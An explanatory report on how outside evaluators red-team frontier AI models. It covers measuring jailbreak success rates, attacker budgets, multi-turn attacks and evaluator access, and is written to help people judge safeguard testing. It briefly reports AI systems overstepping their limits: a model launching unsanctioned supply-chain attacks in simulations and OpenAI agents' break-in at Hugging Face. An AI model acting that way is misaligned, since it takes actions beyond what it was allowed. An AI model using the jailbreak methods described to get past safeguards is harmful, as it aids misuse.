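# Attacker budgets and test settings in third-party red-teaming of frontier AI models

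## What an external red-team test measures

Red-teaming means attacking a system as an enemy would, to find its weaknesses before a real enemy does. In artificial intelligence, the system is usually a language model or a product built on one. To test for misuse, testers pose as people who want help with something dangerous, such as making a chemical weapon or breaking into a computer network, and try to get that help from the model. The companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) run these tests themselves. Outside organisations also run them, before and after a model's release, and often report a single figure, the share of attacks that worked.

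The attacks target safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harm. A developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, screen its inputs and outputs, monitor conversations for signs of misuse and ban the accounts responsible. A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Some jailbreaks work once, on one request, but a universal jailbreak is reusable and works on most harmful requests in a domain, which matters more to someone whose project would need many answers. Testers differ on how many requests a universal jailbreak must work on. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, requires success on more than three quarters of the requests in a domain. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), more loosely defines a universal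 jailbreak as one that works "across a range of malicious requests".

### Why outsiders test, and who they are

Developers know their own models best, but they also have products to sell. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that the public is right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how that has worked out in other industries. They add that publishing more information would not fully solve the problem, because many relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. FAR.AI also objects that developers have mostly compared each model's safeguards with those of its predecessor, which can show that a model has improved but not whether it is secure or how it compares with competitors' models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives another reason for using outside assessors in its *FMF Technical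 Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025): they bring different methods, and a safety conclusion is stronger if it holds up under methods other than the developer's.

The outsiders fall into three rough groups, and most of them depend on somebody.

- **Government institutes.** AISI is a directorate of the UK's science and technology department. It has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and by November it had no permanent leader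 and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).
- **Nonprofits.** FAR.AI compares safeguards across developers by estimating what an attacker would have to spend to break each model, a figure that ran from $58 to more than $14,000 in July 2026. METR is better known for capability work, in particular for measuring how long a task a model can complete on its own.
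- **Companies.** Gray Swan runs benchmarks and public attack competitions with cash prizes. It also markets evaluations to the developers whose models it tests, as Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* makes plain. Cisco, the networking company, has a security research team that publishes jailbreak tests.

### Attack success rate and pass rate

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of cases in which the attacker succeeds. Despite the name, a case in jailbreaking research is usually a harmful request rather than an attack, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. If a tester tries ten attacks for one request and one works, the ASR is 10% when counted by attack and 100% when counted by request.

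Success rates can differ widely depending on whether they count messages or people. In one set of competition results on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people sent about 5.7 million messages to 26 models. Of the messages, 2.8% broke a model, and 1,179 people, or about 26%, managed at least one break. Success seems to have been spread very unevenly. The average participant sent more than 1,200 messages, and if each message had a 2.8% chance of working, almost anyone who sent that many would have broken a model at least once. Some people presumably sent only a handful, which would partly explain why only 26% succeeded, and differences in skill probably explain some of the rest.

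The pass rate is one minus the attack success rate, so a 2% attack success rate is a 98% pass rate. Capability evaluations use a similar term, "pass@k", for the chance that a model solves a task at least once in k tries. AISI uses pass@1 for hacking tasks. A high pass rate in a safeguard test is reassuring, whereas a high pass@k on a dangerous task is a reason to worry.

Some red-teaming does not produce an attack success rate. AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, and each jailbreak proves that the system's safeguards can fail. A success rate is supposed to show how easily they fail, but readers can't judge that without knowing what the tester did.

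### The six parts of a reported rate

Suppose an evaluator reports that "2% of attacks succeed" against a new model. Chouldechova and colleagues treat such a figure as an estimate, just as a survival rate in a clinical trial estimates how future patients will fare. What it estimates depends on a threat model with three components: a criterion for success, a population of harmful requests, and the conditions under which the attacker works. In practice it helps to split up the conditions, which gives six parts in total: the target configuration, the set of harmful requests, the interaction format, the attacker, the budget and the judge. The two invented tests below could both produce the 2% figure.

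| Part | A light test | A demanding test |
|---|---|---|
| Target configuration | Consumer app, all filters on | Same model through a developer interface, filters off |
| Harmful requests | 500 requests across ten kinds of misuse | 50 requests about biological weapons |
| Interaction format | One message, one response | Conversations of up to 20 messages |
| Attacker | A script replaying published jailbreaks | Specialists who revise after each refusal |
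| Budget | One response per request | 1,000 responses per request |
| Judge | A program that looks for the wording of a refusal | Biologists who check the answer |

In the light test, ten of 500 requests got through with little effort from the testers. In the demanding test, specialists who had a thousand tries at each request got through on one request in 50. Most people would draw quite different conclusions about the two models, and each row of the table contributes to that difference.

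**Target configuration** is the exact model version tested, along with its reasoning level, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), filters and type of access. A 2% attack success rate in the consumer app is weak evidence about the same model behind an interface that lacks some of the filters. AISI notes that more permissive access can open up further vulnerabilities. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are the extreme case because users can switch off any separate monitoring and cheaply remove the trained refusals.

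**The set of harmful requests** is the denominator of the success rate. If ten of 500 requests succeed and all ten are in one category of 50, the success rate is 2% overall but 20% in that category. Such unevenness is common. AISI usually finds jailbreaks much more easily outside biological misuse, and even within one category it has seen models answer some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

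The requests may also be less harmful than their label suggests. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined 160 "harmful" requests that Chu and colleagues had written for a large comparison of jailbreaks. Asking without any attack had counted as a success on 31% to 52% of them, depending on the model. One request was for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one, be borderline for seven and be plainly acceptable for two. A success rate on such a set partly measures how often a model answers ordinary questions. A tester could just as easily make the opposite mistake and fill the set with requests so crude that every model refuses them.

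**Interaction format** is whether a test uses single prompts, conversations or long contexts. If 2% of messages succeed across 1,000 conversations of 20 messages each, the 400 successes could be spread over 400 conversations (40%) or concentrated in 20 (2%). A test that uses only single prompts doesn't measure how often attacks succeed over a conversation.

**The attacker** may be a script, another language model, a crowd or an expert. A static attack is fixed beforehand, while an adaptive one changes in response to the target. If the 2% comes from replaying old jailbreaks, it may mainly show that the developer had already seen the same forum posts as the tester. FAR.AI's headline results assume a low-effort attacker, but for some models it found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks when the attacker had real expertise. AISI reports some of its results as the number of hours an expert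 needed.

**Budget** means all the resources the attacker uses, and the number of tries is the easiest part to reason about. If every request is equally vulnerable and each try has an independent probability *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *B* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*B*. With *p* at 2%, that is 18% for ten tries and 87% for a hundred. But if one request in fifty always works and the rest never do, the success rate is 2% for any number of tries. A reader who sees only a one-try rate of 2% therefore can't tell whether the hundred-try rate would be 2% or 87%.

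Researchers have compared jailbreak success rates measured with different numbers of attempts. Huang and colleagues reported an 89% success rate for their own jailbreak method on Llama 2 13B Chat, an older open-weight model, against 31% for a rival method. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the 89% came from choosing the best of 392 responses to each request, while the rival method was allowed only one. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one. In their own test on the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, they sent harmful requests without a jailbreak and drew 50 responses to each at a very random setting. They got at least one success on 83% of the requests.

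A judge, human or machine, decides which responses count as successes, and it sometimes misses real successes or counts failed attacks as successes. The expected reported rate is the true success rate times the share of real successes the judge catches, plus the failure rate times the share of failed attacks the judge counts as successes. These errors distort the result most when the true rate is low. If no attack works but the judge mislabels one safe response in fifty, the tester will report about 2%. If the judge never counts a failed attack as a success but misses half of the real successes, a reported 2% means a true rate of 4%.

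Using the same judge on every model does not remove the problem. In a worked example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the expected judged failure rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two. They also cite the real case of Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model with a distinctive way of responding safely. Two automated judges often marked these safe responses as harmful, but rarely made that error with other models.

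### Testing the safeguards and testing the model

All of this concerns whether safeguards hold. Evaluators separately test what the model could do for an attacker if they failed. Safeguards interfere with these capability tests because a refusal doesn't show what the model knows, so developers often give CAISI versions with "reduced or removed safeguards", as NIST puts it. In one capability study in AISI's report, people without a scientific background wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus, some with a frontier model and some with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher in the group with the model.

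Some tests fit neither description. In September 2026 AISI examined whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would launch unsanctioned attacks during simulated cybersecurity exercises. It turned off the model's cyber classifiers, the filters that block such activity, to see what the model attempts when nothing intervenes (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). The result measures the model's inclinations, not the failure rate of the released product, which includes the filters.

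A release decision needs evidence on both capability and safeguards. A model that knows nothing useful about weapons poses little danger in that area even if it fails every safeguard test, while a very capable model might be dangerous even if only 2% of attacks succeed. Neither result can be inferred from the other. Across the models in one public competition, AISI found almost no correlation between general capability and resistance to attack (an R² of 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit). AISI also warns that a model's compliance with a harmful request may not indicate risk, because the answer may be wrong or useless to a novice. The answers extracted by AISI's own universal jailbreaks are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards, but establishing this requires a capability measurement, and accuracy alone doesn't show that a novice could use the answers.

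Both kinds of test can understate risk if the evaluator puts in too little effort. AISI spent two weeks improving one model's tools and instructions, which raised the model's score on AISI's hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points. In safeguard testing, an attacker who gives up early can miss attacks that would have worked. FAR.AI calls its own leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". People who attack a released model will choose their own requests, methods and budgets, so a low measured rate may not show that the model is safe to release.

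## Stating the claim, the attacker and the access before testing

A tester should write down the claim the test will check before choosing requests or attacks. The claims "a novice cannot get weapons help from this model in a weekend" and "no expert team can find a universal jailbreak in a month" need quite different tests, even though both sound like ways of calling a model safe to release.

For the first claim, a tester could recruit people with no relevant training, give them two days each and judge whether the answers they got would help. In practice, "a novice cannot" means that hardly any novices can, so the tester is estimating a success rate and needs many novices. If 30 people try and all fail, the success rate among similar people could still be nearly 10% (at 95% confidence).

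The second claim is about the best attackers rather than typical ones. A single universal jailbreak refutes it, but one team's failure supports it only weakly, because even if half of all such teams would succeed, the one tested would fail half the time. Hiring thirty expert teams for a month each is impractical, so the support has to come from other details, such as how good the team was, what it knew about the safeguards and whether it was still making progress when time ran out.

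The two claims are also connected, because a novice doesn't need to discover a jailbreak if an expert has already posted one. Testers making a claim about novices should therefore state whether those novices start with whatever is publicly available.

Testers often can't take the claim from the developer. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complains that AI companies don't routinely make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. Cotra is writing about loss of control over AI, but the complaint applies to misuse too. No test could refute "our safeguards are robust" until somebody specifies which attackers the safeguards should withstand, for how long and in which version of the product. Specifying these in advance also prevents a tester who found nothing in three days from deciding afterwards that three days was the relevant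 period.

### Three attackers

The attacker profiles below are illustrative. Their figures are round numbers chosen to show how much attackers can differ, and testers should replace them with estimates for the threat they are assessing.

| | Novice | Skilled individual | Funded team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | A weekend, about 16 hours | Evenings for a month, about 100 hours | Six people full-time for a month, about 1,000 hours |
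| Money | $100 | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| Accounts | One or two | About ten | Hundreds, some held by businesses |
| Skill | Can search for and copy published jailbreaks | Knows either jailbreaking or the dangerous subject well, seldom both | Specialists in both, plus engineers who can automate attacks |

These differences can change the verdict on a model. FAR.AI estimates that the cheapest model to break would cost $58, which the novice could afford. The most expensive would cost more than $14,000, which is beyond the skilled individual's budget but trivial for the team.

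If a funded team fails, a novice with less of everything will probably fail too, provided that the team also tried the simple things a novice would try. Failure by novices is little evidence that a funded team would fail.

Testers sometimes use one kind of person to stand in for another. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how subject experts worked through their own biological scenarios with a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to answer even harmful requests. The experts then scored how much the model would help someone like themselves compared with a novice. Experts can check whether the model's answers are right, but they may not notice which missing step would stop a beginner. Their scores are therefore weaker evidence for a claim about novices than watching novices try, as AISI did in its study of virus-recovery protocols.

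### Fixing the target

The tester also has to pin down what the attackers will attack.

Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release, so outside testers may get a checkpoint, a snapshot saved during training, that differs from what the public later uses. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a model can change significantly even during four weeks of testing. A test of a checkpoint directly supports a claim only about that checkpoint. To extend the claim to the released model, the tester can rerun the attacks on the final version, including those that failed, because late changes can introduce new vulnerabilities as well as fix old ones.

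Many models also let users choose how long the model reasons before it answers, and this can change how often attacks succeed. If users can choose among four reasoning levels and the tester tries only one, the result covers only that level, but real attackers will use whichever level is easiest to attack.

Whether the filters are on changes what the test measures. A test with the filters on measures the combined defence that a user of the product would face, while a test with them off measures only the model's trained refusals. Suppose the same attacks succeed on 20% of requests with the filters off and on 2% with them on. The filters then stopped nine tenths of what got past the model, so the product depends heavily on them. That share may not hold against attackers who know about the filters, because they will design attacks to get past them. A helpful-only model has no trained refusals,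 so its answers are evidence about capability rather than about safeguards. OpenAI reports that outside organisations testing for cyber and biological risks have had access to its models both with and without mitigations.

The same model may be available through both a consumer app and a developer interface (API), which lets customers' own software send it requests. API customers can usually write their own system prompt and automate thousands of attempts. The app may have its own system prompt that causes some of the refusals, and a tester who can't see that prompt can't easily tell whether a poor answer comes from a lack of knowledge or from an instruction. Limits on how fast users can send requests are part of the app's defence, but they may also leave the tester with too few attempts for a reliable result. A tester assessing the whole release has to test every route the public will have,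 or else limit the claim to the routes tested.

The last choice is whether the developer's account bans stay active. Testers usually want them waived, since a ban could end the test early. But a test without bans doesn't measure the full defence. Suppose that one in every 200 attack messages gets an account banned, and that finding a universal jailbreak takes 2,000 messages. The search would then use up about ten accounts. The novice in the table would almost certainly run out of accounts first, the skilled individual would have slightly worse than even odds of finding the jailbreak, and the funded team would barely be affected. A tester with a waiver would find it every time, and so may overstate what a novice could do. To correct for this, the developer can waive the bans but log each one it would have imposed. The tester can then work out how many accounts each attack would have used up.

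### How much access an evaluator gets

Outside testers can make some of these choices only if the developer cooperates. Charnock and colleagues divide that cooperation into access to the model, information about it, and time, and propose three access levels, each adding to the one before.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries and outputs, including the model's written reasoning; checkpoints; a helpful-only version; filters on or off | System prompt, general facts about training data, how the filters work and perform | At least 20 business days |
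| AL2 | Training the model further on the evaluator's own data; control over sampling; output probabilities; the filters' response to each attempt | Settings used in the product, detailed descriptions of the developer's own test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | The model's internal activations and gradients; direct access to the filters | Full internal test reports, filter thresholds, detailed make-up of the training data | More than 20 business days |

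The January 2026 paper suggests AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for step changes or cases where the decision to release depends on the result. It suggests that companies could offer AL2 now. OpenAI and Anthropic have already shared several versions of their filters with AISI and CAISI, along with filter scores and documented vulnerabilities. When the paper was published, no outside evaluator seemed to have tried AL3's deepest access on a closed model.

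The proposal is mainly about testing for dangerous capabilities, where more access is nearly always better. In safeguard testing, though, an evaluator who can see how strongly a filter reacted to each attempt can improve an attack much faster than an outsider who sees only a refusal. This extra access is useful for finding weaknesses, but the resulting success rate no longer estimates what an ordinary attacker would achieve with the same number of tries. A claim about outsiders needs at least some testing with only the access they have.

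The 20 days come from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a set of commitments that AI companies can sign. Charnock and colleagues read the Code's Appendix 3.4 as treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods, but elsewhere in the paper they say the Code requires them. If it does, a developer that gives an evaluator only ten days has broken a commitment, unless the case is one of the exceptions. If 20 days is instead a norm, the developer may be able to justify departing from it. Under either reading, the word "most" leaves room for shorter tests. Charnock and colleagues concede that the Code is open to interpretation and that following "best practice" may not be enough to comply with it.

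In practice, outside evaluators have had far less time. Charnock and colleagues note that they had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can find obvious vulnerabilities but usually can't design new methods or rerun failed tests. Testing the claim that no expert team can find a universal jailbreak in a month takes roughly the full 20 days. A developer might offer four teams a week each instead, but that is a different test, because a single team can spend the fourth week building on what it learned in the first three.

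Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. In a frontier AI audit, as they define it, outsiders get deep but secure access to information the public can't see. They use it to check rigorously whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and to judge its systems and practices by the relevant standards. At the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about particular systems. At the second, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the company. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term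 goal for the leading developers, and say that the top two aren't yet feasible.

If a developer gives a tester an interface and says it is identical to the product, even a thorough test may rely on an unverified statement about the target. An auditor with access to deployment records could check that statement. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to define their own metrics instead of validating the company's chosen approach. That would include choosing the claim and the attacker.

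### The agreements of late 2026

Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 required evaluators to get the company's written approval before publishing, and classed the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offered to pay all its assessors, though some declined, and said that payment never depended on the results.

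OpenAI and Anthropic have since begun placing evaluators inside the company. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, which will publish its own risk assessments. The Ukrainian-language *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood* (Syzov, 2026) gives more of the terms. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto publication but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture details. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but not what was removed.

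The first results suggest that redaction can still remove a lot. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is broader than the narrow categories it had described in October. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could disclose all this and list important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know that they are taking much of the argument on trust.

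OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each with an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Most of the detail comes from the assessors:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. In a statement that Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces, Apollo says that OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to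 attest, Apollo can say so.
- **Transluce** has six weeks, starting in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can ask for more access, OpenAI decides, and Transluce will report what it asked for and what it got. It can't publish results on internal-only models, although the unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It takes no payment, but OpenAI must approve its staff.
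- **METR** will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, and has preliminarily agreed to test its monitoring as well.
- **Goodfire** will analyse the models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers say OpenAI's new programme falls far short of that. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

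For a misuse test, the scope of these agreements matters as much as the depth of access. OpenAI's first phase concentrates on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so it won't show how often outsiders can jailbreak the released product. Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is closer to a misuse test, since it includes red-teaming models and testing their safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, which may make it awkward for Accenture to publish bad news about Anthropic.

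### Why developers limit access, and what evaluators reply

Developers worry mainly about leaks. An evaluator who learns how to get past a filter has information that would help an attacker, and one with access to a helpful-only model could misuse the model directly. Charnock and colleagues add that output probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture, and that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them. Anthropic similarly says it does not publish everything because some safety information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what evaluators publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

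Attackers do target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed in *Update on Security at METR* that attackers stole a key to public models in March and ran up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either incident, but it called both near-misses and increased its spending on security.

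Giving testers access also takes staff time. Somebody at the company has to set up accounts, supervise visitors and answer questions, often just before a release, when everyone is busy. A longer test may also delay the release.

The usual reply to the security worry is that other industries already let outsiders see sensitive material. Charnock and colleagues suggest interfaces that let evaluators run deep tests while the model's parameters stay on the developer's servers, accounts that expire automatically, logs of who opened what, and on-site reading rooms. Brundage and colleagues would let a few members of an audit team see the most sensitive material under a strict non-disclosure agreement. To save staff time, Charnock and colleagues recommend a dedicated liaison and standard terms, such as the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations.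 These measures seem adequate for most of AL1 and AL2. Their adequacy is less certain for AL3, where a leak could do far more damage and there is little experience to go on.

Publishing a working jailbreak is dangerous. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* treats universal jailbreaks like conventional security vulnerabilities, which Transluce reports to the developer before disclosing them publicly. OpenAI's principles for assessors also include time to fix findings before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a delay does the public little harm if it has a fixed end, but an open-ended one could let the developer block publication.

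Some evaluators argue that limited access defeats the purpose of testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing only the final checkpoint couldn't have caught incidents such as OpenAI agents' break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures and monitoring as much as on the model. The argument is strong when the danger comes from the model's own behaviour inside the company. It is weaker for misuse by the public, because the public will attack the final version, and a red team with an ordinary account and enough time can learn a lot about that version.

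Before release, though, the developer decides whether to give evaluators even that much access. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to AISI for testing. An evaluator refused early access has to wait until the model is on sale and then test the public product with its filters and bans active.

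## Single prompts against conversations

After choosing the target, the tester has to decide how the attackers will talk to it. In a single-turn attack, they send one prompt and get one response. In a multi-turn attack, they hold a conversation, and the model reads each new message together with everything before it. Single-turn tests are easy to run, and a tester can send the same few thousand prompts to every new model. But people mostly use chatbots in conversation, and several studies report that models which refuse nearly every harmful single prompt comply much more often when the attacker continues the conversation.

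It is hard to say how much of that is due to the conversation itself, because most of these studies changed several other things along with the number of turns.

### Cisco's study of 15 closed models

In May 2026, Cisco security researchers Conley and Chang (2026) published *Proprietary Problems*, which compares single prompts with multi-turn conversations on 15 closed models, whose parameters the developers keep private. The 15 include Grok 4.1 Fast twice, with and without reasoning. The researchers sent 2,006 single prompts to each model, 30,090 in all. They also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations, using strategies such as role-play and gradual escalation.

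Single-turn attack success rates ran from 2.19% to 64.91%, and multi-turn rates from 7.89% to 88.30%. The table shows nine of the 15.

| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
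| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |

The other six models (four Claude models and two smaller versions of GPT-5.4) had multi-turn rates between 12% and 17%. A buyer who saw only the single-turn rates would think GPT-5.4 far safer than Nova 2 Lite, but the multi-turn rates reverse that ranking.

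Cisco, which sells AI security products, argues in its summary of the study that if no model is safe under repeated attack, protection has to move outside the model. It then names its own product, Cisco AI Defense. This commercial interest is a reason to look closely at how the researchers got their numbers, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong. The rates are also for models without the system prompts and filters that a finished product might add.

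### Testing the comparison

To measure what conversation adds, a tester has to pursue the same harmful requests in single prompts and in conversations. Conley and Chang's "paired" evaluation pairs each model's two results, but they never say that the two formats shared requests. Cisco's summary mentions the "same prompt banks", but this means that every model faced the same material.

The category labels suggest that the single prompts and the multi-turn conversations contained different requests. The most successful content types among the single prompts were hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. The high-scoring categories in the multi-turn set included murder, forest exploitation and the extraction of hidden prompts. The researchers also chose some of their material because it already had a high success rate, and there is no evidence that they did so equally for both formats.

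The Nova results support the same conclusion. Nova Lite's attack success rate fell from 63.61% with single prompts to 28.87% in conversations. If the conversations had been the same attacks with extra turns added, the rate could hardly have fallen, because later messages can't undo a success. The published figures don't show what caused the drop. The conversations may have begun harmlessly and never reached a request as effective as the single prompts. Or the Nova models may readily produce profanity and specialised advice, in which case their high single-turn rates may not indicate much danger.

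This comparison lacks what Chouldechova and colleagues call "conceptual coherence." Two rates are worth comparing only if the quantities they estimate would be worth comparing when measured perfectly. A million more attacks of each kind would give a very precise difference between the two sets of attacks, but they still wouldn't show the effect of turns.

The multi-turn sample is also smaller than it looks. Each model faced about 466 attacks, but these came from only about 97 conversations, with nearly five attacks in each. Conley and Chang calculate their margins of error as if every attack were independent. They don't explain how the attacks within a conversation are related, but those attacks probably share a goal or some context, so if one works, the next is more likely to work.

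To correct for correlated outcomes within a conversation, statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of attacks per conversation and *ρ* is the correlation. For a success rate near 25%, the half-width of the 95% confidence interval is about 4 percentage points if the attacks are independent and about 7 if the correlation is 0.5. It is about 9 if all the attacks in a conversation succeed or fail together, because the effective sample size is then the number of conversations.

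The large gaps remain even under the harshest correction. GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate could then be anywhere from about 16% to 33%, still far above 2.74%. But the order of the safer models is no longer reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 (16.20%) and Nova 2 Lite (7.89%) are about 8 points apart. With the two results treated as separate samples, the margin of error on that difference is about 4 points if attacks are independent and about 9 if conversations are the unit. Eight of the 15 models fall within that 8-point range, so their order is weak evidence of which is safer.

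### The effect of reasoning mode

In a much cleaner comparison from the same study, Conley and Chang ran Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off and then on, using the same test system and prompt banks. Turning reasoning on cut the multi-turn attack success rate from 88.30% to 43.47%, a drop of 44.83 points. Even if the conversation is the right unit of analysis, the margin of error on that drop is only about 12 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

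On single prompts, the same switch lowered the rate by only about 10 percentage points, from 34.15% to 23.98%. A tester who used only single prompts would have concluded that reasoning helped a little. The difference may be because a model that reasons before answering can review a conversation and detect where it is heading, while a single prompt gives it less to review. Conley and Chang did not test this or any other explanation.

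This comparison shows how much a model's results can differ between reasoning levels, especially in conversations. It doesn't show that reasoning makes models safer in general, because it is one result on one developer's model, and outsiders can't confirm that reasoning is the only thing xAI changes between the two modes.

### What else changes with the number of turns

Moving from single prompts to conversations usually changes four things at once. The model receives the request in pieces, mixed with its own earlier replies. The attacker gets more calls to the target model, can adapt to the model's replies, and is often a skilled person rather than a script. Any of these changes alone could raise the success rate.

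Extra calls to the target model could account for much of the gap between single-turn and multi-turn success rates in Cisco's figures. If each attempt on GPT-5.4 had an independent 2.74% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed about 24% of the time, almost exactly the multi-turn rate. Matching the multi-turn rate would take about five attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 and seven for Gemini 3 Pro. Real attempts at one request are not independent, so the number of attempts needed would be higher. But Conley and Chang don't report how many target calls a multi-turn attack used, so their figures don't show how much of the increase comes from repeated attempts.

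*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of persistence more directly, by running five published multi-turn methods on 159 harmful requests under two sets of limits. The first allowed up to 50 interactions with the target. The second allowed at most ten, capped retries and ruled out restarts. On GPT-5, the tighter limits lowered the success rate by an average of 17 percentage points. The methods evidently differed in how much they relied on repeated tries. One fell from 81.1% to 45.9%, while another barely changed (24.1% and 24.8%).

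Adapting to the model's replies also seems to help. Two of the five methods write each message after reading the conversation so far. The other three plan the conversation beforehand and, at most, revise a message that fails. With ten interactions, the two adaptive methods broke GPT-5 on 18.3% and 25.2% of requests, and the planned ones on between 7.6% and 11.3%, counting only successes on which three automated judges agreed. The methods also differ in other ways, so Zhang and colleagues say only that better use of the model's replies may explain the difference.

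Attackers sometimes succeed without adapting to the model's replies. *ADVERSA* (2026) describes 15 conversations with frontier models, each of up to ten rounds, in which the attacker achieved four jailbreaks. Three came in the first round, and the fourth came after the attacker met a refusal and changed approach. The multi-turn success rate was therefore 27%, but a test that stopped after one message would have found 20%. The sample is tiny, but any tester can easily record the turn at which each success came.

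*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) is the study in which human skill is hardest to separate from the other factors. Experienced red-teamers attacked four defended versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model. Up to three people worked on each of 240 harmful requests, one after another and without sharing notes, for at most 30 minutes each. On the three defences where a comparison was possible, the humans' success rate was between 19.6 and 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated single-turn attacks combined.

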